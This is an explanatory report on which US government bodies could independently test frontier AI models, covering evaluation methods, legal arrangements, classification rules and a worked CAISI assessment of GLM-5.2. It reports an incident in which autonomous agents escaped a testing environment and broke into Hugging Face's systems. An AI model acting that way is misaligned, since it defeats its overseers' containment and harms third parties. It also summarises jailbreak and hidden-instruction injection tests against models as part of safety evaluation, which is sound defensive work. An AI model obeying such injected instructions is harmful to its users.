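# US government bodies and national laboratories that could test AI systems for safety

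## What independent AI testing needs and who could do it

Independent AI testing is testing by people who do not answer to the company that built the model. Several public and publicly funded research bodies in the United States already do some of this work or have the means to do it. They include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems; the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories; DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the military and the intelligence agencies; and MITRE and RAND, two non-profit organisations that work mostly for the government. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

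Developers test these models themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, criticised reliance on self-testing in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". According to Brundage (2026), AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessors can confirm a company's safety claims, bring independent methods and fill gaps in expertise, but only "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the company to decide when.

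### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses the word for the whole measurement process, including the questions, the test conditions, and the grading. This broad usage is sensible because the same questions can produce very different scores under different conditions.

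The simplest evaluations are multiple-choice exams that a computer marks. Others ask open-ended questions and need a marking scheme. In an agentic evaluation, the model gets software tools and a long task, such as breaking into a practice network. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Any of these counts as a pre-deployment test if the testers finish it before the model's public release.

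*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out the steps of testing in order. The network consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. The guide covers only automatically graded tests, but most of its steps apply more widely. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model would help a criminal break into a company's network. The tester first writes down the purpose of the test and a precise definition of the ability being tested, then chooses the tasks. Some public task sets are "saturated", meaning that every leading model scores so high that the results no longer separate them. Others may have leaked into the model's training data, so that a good score partly reflects memory. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces that risk. The tester next fixes the protocol (the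 wording of prompts, the choice of items and the scoring), writes the code, runs it and looks for faults. If another AI model does the marking, people should also mark a representative sample and compare the results.

The tester also has to do capability elicitation, which means working to bring out what the model can do. A model that refuses or misreads a prompt gets a low score whatever its ability, so a hurried test tends to understate the danger. Too much tuning to the test tasks overstates it. Giving every model the same prompts makes the comparison cleaner, but giving each model the prompts that suit it best shows more about what a determined user could get out of it.

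Behind these steps stand eight jobs. Somebody has to do each of them, though it need not be the same somebody:

1. Writing the method: choosing the danger to measure, the tasks that stand in for it and the scoring.
2. Obtaining access to the model, either to its inputs and outputs alone or also to its internal workings.
3. Supplying expertise on the danger, since only a virologist or a weapons designer can reliably tell a dangerous answer from a confident wrong one.
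4. Providing a secure place and computing power, ideally a testbed, which is a prepared computing environment where testers can repeat a test under the same conditions.
5. Running the test, elicitation included.
6. Checking it, by repeating the run or going through the transcripts and scores.
7. Publishing it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that its British counterpart UK AISI summarises, favours openness about aims and methods while holding back weapons-related and hacking test sets and the tricks that defeated a model's safeguards.
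8. Acting on it, for example by delaying a release, demanding a fix or warning users.

Dividing the jobs among several bodies can limit an evaluator's independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over design (who decides what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computers, data, money and access to the model). It codes twelve African evaluation projects and each member's role in three joint exercises of the international network. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. In one 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record shows no Kenyan team running a model.

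The mechanism does not depend on geography, though twelve projects is a small sample and computing is scarcer in Africa than in Washington. A NIST team that designs a test and runs it on a borrowed Energy Department supercomputer is in much the same position if the department can take the machine back at will. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluator to control its infrastructure when the provider cannot withdraw the resources during the funded period. American agencies could meet that standard fairly cheaply by committing machines and staff for a fixed term.

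Computing power cannot always make up for a lack of access to a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to do an auditor's job and varied how much of the target model each could see, how many queries it got and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditing network helped most in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Access to the model's internals was decisive in catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Some access to the internals also helped a good deal in spotting lies by language models, but deeper access added little. The first two experiments used small, custom-built classifiers, and the lie-detection experiment used four open models far smaller than today's frontier models, so the exact trade-offs may not apply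 to frontier models. The findings are still useful to government, because its laboratories own a lot of computing power but depend on companies for access to their models unless a law compels it.

### Independent of whom

A government tester has to be independent of the developer, which is what people usually mean by "independent", and also of agencies that want to use the model and of political direction.

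A tester is independent of the developer if it can choose the questions, interpret the results and publish them without the developer's permission. Adan and colleagues add two conditions: the tester must be able to run and repeat the tests, and must last long enough to keep doing so as new models appear. A 2026 inquiry fell well short of these standards. It followed an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

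Funding can also give developers influence over evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends for its income on the company it is judging. A public body with its own budget from Congress has less need of such a fund, which is one of the better arguments for using public bodies.

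Independence from the agencies that use AI gets less attention, and Adan and colleagues leave it out of their framework. A military or intelligence agency that wants to buy a model, or to exploit its hacking ability, has reasons to hope for a favourable result, to rush the testing, or to keep a weakness secret because it is useful. The same agency may employ the people who understand the danger best. The NSA, for example, does not depend on AI developers for its budget and knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but it belongs to a department that buys and uses AI.

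Independence from political direction means that elected officials and their appointees do not choose the findings. They may properly set priorities and budgets, so the limit of acceptable influence is hard to define. Since autumn 2026 the federal government has called AI "super intelligence", or "SI", under an executive order of 29 September quoted by Hendrix (2026) in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. Official titles changed too, and the AI testing centre inside NIST was renamed from CAISI to CAISSI. Officials could use the same chain of command to tell the centre which models to test or which results to withhold, although the change of vocabulary does not itself damage its measurements.

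### Legal forms and what each permits

A civilian agency such as NIST is part of the government. Federal employees do the work or supervise it, and the agency can sign agreements and publish in its own name. It has no product to sell, and NIST has no weapons or spying mission that would make it an eager customer for AI systems. But it is vulnerable to political pressure, because its leaders answer to a cabinet secretary and Congress funds it year by year.

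DARPA and IARPA fund research through programme managers, who define a problem, pick outside teams and pay them. One common method is the broad agency announcement, a public call for research ideas. Under the rewritten federal purchasing rules in *FAR Overhaul*, agencies may use it for basic and applied research and for development not tied to buying a specific system, and experts in the field must review the proposals. This method suits research into how to test AI but is a poor fit for a standing service that examines every new model, because that is routine work rather than research.

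A federally funded research and development centre, or FFRDC, is a research organisation that a contractor runs for a government sponsor. The contractor may be a university, a non-profit or an industrial firm. Section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules, reserves this form for long-term research needs that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The centre gets unusual access to government data, employees and facilities, and to suppliers' proprietary information. In return, it must act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

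That access to proprietary information is valuable for AI testing because developers worry about trade secrets, and an FFRDC already has a duty not to exploit them. But the rule mainly requires independence from commercial interests. The sponsor can see everything and also controls the centre's future. *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* limits each agreement to five years, after which it is reviewed and may be renewed. A centre sponsored by the Defense Department therefore depends on an agency that wants to use AI.

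An FFRDC may not use its privileged access to compete with the private sector, and it may not bid against ordinary companies when a federal agency asks for proposals. It may work for an agency other than its sponsor only if the private sector does not offer the work, the sponsor permits the arrangement, and the work fits the centre's mission or special competence. The other agency must also document why it is not using a company. Because private AI evaluators now exist, an FFRDC would have trouble justifying a routine benchmark run for another agency. A test that requires weapons secrets or a government facility is much easier to justify.

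These rules are being rewritten. According to the law firm Wiley (2026), in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, virtually all agencies already use new model texts in place of the old FAR. The government formally proposed the new version of the FFRDC part on 18 September 2026 and has given no date for a final rule. The substance is nearly the same, but the new text no longer includes profit-making organisations in its examples of an FFRDC's possible outside customers, a small change that could matter for AI testing. The list is only illustrative, so a sponsor could presumably still allow paid work for an AI developer.

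Creating a new FFRDC for AI testing is possible but slow. The sponsor has to verify that no existing source can meet the need, give at least 90 days' public notice unless a law requires the new centre, and get approval from the agency's head.

A contractor-run national laboratory is also an FFRDC, but the government owns the site and the equipment. The Department of Energy's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center Sponsoring Agreement* (2024) makes the operating contract the sponsoring agreement, so the duties on conflicts of interest and objectivity bind the contractor directly. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, oversees the weapons laboratories.

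MITRE and RAND are non-profit parents that run FFRDCs and also do other work. The ban on FFRDCs bidding against companies need not apply to that other work, so RAND could compete for an AI testing contract, or take a foundation grant for testing, through a unit outside its FFRDCs. This makes the parent more flexible than a national laboratory, but it also makes separation between the two sides more important, because a developer's money on one side could cast doubt on the other's independence. The Defense Department's supplement, *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, addresses one such conflict. It bars the department from funding one of its FFRDCs if a board member also sits on the board of a profit-making defence contractor, unless the centre has a conflict-of-interest policy that the department has approved. This rule covers board members shared with AI developers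 that have defence contracts.

### Agreements that join them

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two bodies intend to cooperate on. Agencies can sign one quickly, as the Commerce and Energy departments did in 2024, but it normally transfers no money and gives neither side much recourse if the other stops cooperating.

An interagency agreement is a firmer arrangement in which one agency orders work from another and pays for it, usually under the Economy Act, which allows such purchases. NIST could use one to buy computing time or the labour of weapons specialists. When the supplier is an FFRDC, the requirements on sponsor permission and private competition also apply.

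A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, lets a federal laboratory work with an outside organisation such as an AI company. Under the definition in the Department of Energy's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)*, both sides may contribute staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the outside organisation may give money to the other side. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone* lists testing and evaluation among the permitted uses. Two federal agencies cannot use a CRADA on their own because at least one party must be non-federal.

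A CRADA suits a developer that wants its model tested without handing over trade secrets, but its terms are less favorable to independence. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) allows the outside partner to pay the full cost of NIST's work. It also allows both parties to keep protected information confidential for up to five years, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear. NIST does require that a CRADA present no conflict of interest for the agency or its project staff. A careful agreement would specify what the laboratory may publish before the test starts. For contractor-run laboratories, the statute, in the copy hosted by APECCP, also requires the parent agency to approve both the agreement and a joint statement of the work before the laboratory signs.

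### Clearances and nuclear secrets

Testing for some dangers involves classified information, so the law limits who may do it. A security clearance is a finding that a person may see classified information up to a certain level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). Most classified information is National Security Information, which officials classify under an executive order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 separately governs nuclear weapons information and gives the Energy Department authority over it across the government, according to the Federal Register (2018) notice for the current rule.

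This nuclear information is called Restricted Data. The eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. New information that fits the definition is classified from the start, until the department's Director of Classification decides otherwise. Under the eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify even information that a private party generated without a government contract.

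This makes it difficult for anyone outside the system to test AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge. A good test set would contain correct answers about weapon design, and those answers are secret. Evaluators without access to them cannot tell whether a model's reply is right, and evaluators with access may disclose a secret by marking a reply "correct" on an unclassified computer. The model's output could also contain Restricted Data that the testers did not intend to produce. According to the Department of Energy's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010), only a trained and appointed classifier may review a document that might contain such data. Private organisations can obtain access permits, but under the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw, these cover civil uses of atomic energy, not weapons.

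The Energy Department presumes that basic science in biology and chemistry is outside Restricted Data, so a university or non-profit can build a serious test of biological risk without a nuclear clearance. This is a large part of why outside groups can do more on biological danger than on nuclear danger, though some details of threats may still be classified under the executive order.

Secrecy can also hide a bad result. The nuclear rule forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, conceal inefficiency or restrain competition, and they may not initially classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret. A tester with access who suspects abuse may challenge the classification, and the agency that receives the challenge has 60 days to give a first response. Members of the public may also propose declassification, but they have to describe the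 information, which they have probably never seen.

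## NIST: measurement standards and pre-release testing

NIST's ordinary work is public and includes calibrating instruments, selling reference materials, accrediting laboratories and keeping the National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of software flaws. Companies follow its standards because they find them useful, or because a customer or regulator insists. NIST itself cannot fine a company or stop a product's release. It takes the same approach to AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last revised in September 2026, lists research, testing, guidelines and help in applying them.

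Standards for AI testing are still at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests, and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In August 2026, NIST released a broader draft, AI 200-2, which it announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*.

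Part of the difficulty is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. NIST gives the example of a benchmark that records how often a model answers maths problems correctly, which people cite as evidence of "mathematical reasoning". Similarly, a model that can solve hacking puzzles may not be able to attack a company. A measurement agency is a natural place to work on this problem, since running more tests is not enough to settle it.

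### From safety institute to "super intelligence" centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's work has changed less than its name. It made a research agreement with the company Scale AI in February 2025, under its first name, and the agreement produced its first benchmark in October 2026, under the centre's third name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. On its careers page, NIST describes an Agent Security team, which attacks AI agents to find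 their weaknesses, and an Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in real workplaces. The centre also has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to help evaluate models that federal offices may buy.

### Access to models before release

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first developers to sign access agreements, which covered major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to pre-deployment tests. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the aim was to find out whether the models' abilities create cybersecurity risks. Officials from other agencies can take part through a task force at the centre, in classified settings where necessary. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that companies could not do national security testing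 on their own.

The agreements were a reversal for the Trump administration, which had earlier dropped AI security reviews as too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive traces the change to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws.

The centre often gets a different version of a model from the one the public uses. A commercial model is usually protected in two ways: it is trained to refuse some requests, and separate software screens its inputs and outputs. In its published comparisons, the centre tested American models with the screening software off to measure ability and on to measure the safeguards. Testing without the software makes sense because anyone who steals the model or gets round the filter will have access to its unfiltered abilities.

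The centre did not remove the first layer, so a model could still refuse. A developer that retrained its model to stop refusing might therefore get higher ability scores than the centre did, though the centre's scores are closer to the model's true maximum than those a member of the public could get.

Developers give this access voluntarily. No statute obliges them to submit a model to the centre, and the centre cannot delay a release. When the centre finds a problem, NIST hopes for what it calls "voluntary product improvements". A separate classified process under Executive Order 14409 covers models with strong hacking ability and involves the National Security Agency. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said the centre should publish what it is testing for as well as whom it is testing with. NIST later took down its press release about the May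 agreements.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the centre's testing in 21 pages, with enough detail to follow the method step by step.

The testers first chose nine benchmarks in four fields: hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers built, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It can capture up to 16 "flags" per flaw, from crashing the program to running any code it chooses, and its score is the share of flags it captures. CTF-Archive consists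 of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from an Arizona State University platform. In PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

Next they downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own cloud servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to serve to customers. To check the installation, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. They used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through commercial cloud services.

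The results also depended on elicitation, the way the centre equipped and prompted the model. Most tasks that required the model to act over many steps used the same simple agent software, with a fixed limit on how much text the model could read and write. On the mathematics tests, the centre used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, a large effect for a few lines of formatting instructions. A tester who overlooked the prompt's effect would have reported the gap as a difference in mathematical ability.

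These are some of the scores, rounded to the nearest percent. The standard errors are about 1 point on ExploitBench, 2.5 to 4.5 points on CTF-Archive and PortBench, and 2 points or less on the other tests. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21 | 57 | 38 | 41 |
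| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 66 | 48 | 71 |
| PortBench (private software test) | 42 | 80 | 61 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software test) | 75 | 90 | 87 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91 | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

The last two tests are saturated, so they are of little use for judging which model is better. The software rows are more useful, because Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In an earlier evaluation by the centre, Opus 4.6, an older model than either, scored 79% on the public software test and 60% on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored about 4 points lower on the public test and about 18 points lower on PortBench, which is private. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on the public problems, or many like them, but the two tests also require somewhat different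 skills, so the difference isn't proof. It is still a good reason for a public body to keep its own unpublished questions.

The centre combined the nine scores into one using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The odds that a model solves a task (its chance of succeeding divided by its chance of failing) are e raised to the power θ − δ. The centre found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescaled ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten.

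In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2 by this method, about six months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. On hacking alone, it scored level with Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The method assumes that a harder task is harder for every model, which isn't quite true. For example, Mythos Preview is far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks but has no lead on hacking puzzles, and no single number can show that difference. The result also depends on which benchmarks are included.

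Finally, the centre tested the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests the centre wrote, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a model out of refusing. But it refused none when they gave it ten of the ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks without any stated bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The biology test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it shows how readily the model helps, but not whether that help is dangerous.

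The testers also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that it had to read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. An automated system that kept generating new attacks was less successful against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but more successful than against closed American ones. This comparison is weak evidence because it used a single attack task and five runs.

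All these safeguard results are a best case for an open-weight model, as CAISI acknowledges, since anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. The ability scores are limited too, because the centre capped the budget for each task and a determined attacker could spend more. They also depend on how the test is set up. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench here, but 24% in an assessment of a different model that the centre published with its British counterpart less than a week later. That gap is a little surprising given the standard error of 0.9, and the most likely explanation is a change in how the test was run, which a standard error does not capture.

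Even so, the main hacking result has held up. UK AISI ran its own tasks and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking skills. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was only about as good as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The two government teams used partly different tests and got nearly the same answer, which is better evidence for the result than either team's error bars.

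### The other published evaluations

CAISI has published a series of these reports on Chinese models. In 2025 it evaluated several DeepSeek models and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. It tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November of that year.

The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of May 2026 is the best example of why outside testing is useful. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, whose tests included private benchmarks, put it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek looked worst. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that the model cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

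Most of these reports came after anyone could download the model, too late for a warning to stop it spreading. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came sooner, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. In one test, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there shows that a model can attack small, poorly protected systems, but not that it could break into a bank.

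### How much error a score contains

NIST AI 800-3, a report from early 2026, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. An evaluation score is an estimate, and two people can calculate its error differently without either making an arithmetic mistake. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of questions the benchmark is supposed to represent. Executive Gov notes that the two can differ and need separate calculations.

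In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, a model attempts each question five times. The model always gets 60 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each attempt at the other 20, so its expected score is 70%.

If a tester just wants to know how well the model does on these 100 questions, the only error comes from luck on the 20 coin-flip questions. The standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the true figure is probably between 68% and 72%. But testers usually want to know how the model would do on similar questions in general, and these 100 might be unusually easy. Including that uncertainty raises the standard error to about 4 points and widens the range to roughly 62% to 78%.

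Treating the 500 answers as 500 independent pieces of evidence, a common shortcut, gives an error of about 2 points, which is wrong for both purposes. Increasing the attempts per question from five to fifty reduces the narrow error to 0.3 points but leaves the broad error at 4, which only more questions will reduce.

Now suppose a rival model scores 74% with similar margins of error. It is clearly better on this benchmark, but a tester who looks only at the two totals can't be sure it is better at the kind of work the benchmark represents. NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a more complex tool that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Because both models answered the same questions, this can separate a real difference in ability from an easy set of questions. The GLM-5.2 report uses a closely related item response method. The mixed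 model gives more precise error estimates only if its assumptions about the data are right, and many evaluators still use simpler methods.

These statistical methods don't correct for a bad prompt, a leaked test or a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, which are often bigger errors for government decisions. But statistical errors are easy to fix, and a regulator that set a threshold at 70% would need to know whether a score of 72% had really crossed it.

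### Uplift studies

Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person, which benchmarks can't show because they have no human user. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked on 24 November 2026 for comments on a draft of SP 2400-801, a set of practices for these studies. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, and the practices are guidance rather than rules.

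Researchers need guidance because small choices in an uplift study can decide the result. They have to choose participants who resemble the people they are worried about, assign them at random to work with or without the model, and stop the group without it from secretly using another AI system. They have to finish before the model is out of date. People also vary much more than repeated runs of a program do. If 20 of 50 people complete a task without the model and 28 of 50 complete it with the model, the apparent uplift is 16 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 3 to plus 35, so this study of 100 people would not show whether the model helps.

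The centre's Applied Systems team also uses uplift studies outside weapons research, to measure how AI changes productivity at work. NIST lists workforce uplift as one purpose of its agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. Weapons studies use much the same method but are a lot harder to run safely.

### Tests that developers have not seen

NIST has two newer projects that keep test data from developers. One is the AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes it as a testbed that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. NIST has tested face recognition software in a similar way for years, running companies' programs on images that the companies do not have. The approach suits a neutral agency because competitors have to trust whoever holds the test questions. Its weakness is that someone has to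 keep writing new ones.

The centre made the other test, DualChem, under a CRADA with Scale AI, which builds AI testing tools for companies and governments. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same process could produce a medicine or a poison, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests.

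Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. The models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

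That last finding is the useful one, because it points to a specific fault in how developers train models to refuse. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Scale's Madhu Sehwag said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get, but a set of questions can't measure that, because a novice with a correct answer still has to find the ingredients and do the chemistry. The division of labour also deserves some caution, since Scale's customers include private companies and it published the results itself. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, said the government should analyse the results and make the decisions. That is the right principle, but the centre needs enough staff to check a contractor's work.

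### Money and leadership

The centre is small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Some reports instead give $55 million, a figure from the text of NIST's appropriations. That figure most likely covers AI research and measurement across NIST, which does a good deal of AI work outside the centre, including its cybersecurity guidance. The $10 million figure is therefore the better guide to how much model testing the centre can pay for.

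Even the larger sum has to cover a long list of duties. IFP, a think tank, sorted the centre's assignments into four groups to estimate their cost. The assignments include bringing AI experts into government and developing tests of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre. This is a reasonable request from a company that wants competent testers, but it is a little awkward for an agency to have the companies it tests lobby for its budget.

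CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, had held senior posts at the Energy Department and MITRE. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that he resigned in July after three months. A department official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there still wasn't one in November. Reports from that summer show that testing can continue under an acting head, but it is harder for someone with another full-time job to negotiate access with five large developers or resist pressure from above.

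### What the centre stopped publishing

In June 2026 the administration reportedly ordered the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to *The Wall Street Journal*, which cited several people familiar with the matter. In November, ABC News reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" and that members of Congress had begun asking about it in August.

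Taken literally, the November claim is wrong. The centre published all of the following after the reported order:

- 17 July: CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment.
- 23 July: the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared.
- 17 September: the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, the centre rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.
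- Autumn: the centre issued a guide to handling incidents during the training and testing of AI systems.
- 24 November: the draft on uplift studies came out, two weeks after the news story.

Other parts of NIST kept publishing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on 2 November, and a week later NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute from the centre's first years, but no such test, and no report devoted to an American model, since the centre changed its name in June 2025. The list is incomplete (it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report, for example), but it is clear enough that American models now appear only as comparisons in reports on Chinese ones. The July report on GLM-5.2 gave hacking scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by name, about five weeks after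 the order to stop.

So the order, if reports of it are accurate, did not end the centre's publishing. It may have blocked planned reports on American models, or it may have confirmed an existing practice, as the centre had already published nothing on them for a year. The list also shows no new assessment of any model, Chinese or American, after 17 September. That could be a wider halt, but a gap of a few weeks in November was not unusual, since nearly six months passed between the Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 evaluations.

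Some secrecy about American models is defensible. The centre sees them before release under agreements with their developers, and a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could help attackers. It can test open-weight Chinese models without anyone's permission. Still, outsiders can't check the centre's work on the models where a warning before release might lead to changes, only on models it has no influence over.

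### Closeness to the White House

Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics cited by ABC News fear that political staff could change or soften findings to please the technology industry. The informal arrangement increases that risk because there may be no record of who asked for what.

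Other people think the president's attention could bring more prominence, and perhaps more money, to a small office with an acting head and $10 million. The argument has some merit. Access to models depends on developers' goodwill, and a developer is less likely to refuse a request that the White House supports. Congress sets the budget, but it considers what the president asks for.

The two views are compatible, since the same office could fund the centre and pressure it. The centre's ability to resist pressure depends largely on what it commits to before testing. By fixing its benchmarks before it tested DeepSeek V4, it made it harder for anyone inside or outside government to pick tests afterwards that gave the result they wanted. It could do the same for American models by publishing the list of tests in advance, with a date for releasing at least a summary of the scores. The White House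 could still overrule the centre, but people would notice.

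## The National Security Agency: classified tests of hacking ability

The National Security Agency often gathers foreign intelligence by breaking into computers, and it defends secret government networks against countries that do the same. In June 2026, an executive order gave its director the job of deciding which AI models count as dangerously good at hacking. The NSA's tests are secret, and the rules around them reportedly cover only closed models, which run on their developers' servers. NIST's AI testing centre, by contrast, publishes its methods, and its recent reports are about Chinese models that anyone can download.

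### What Executive Order 14409 says

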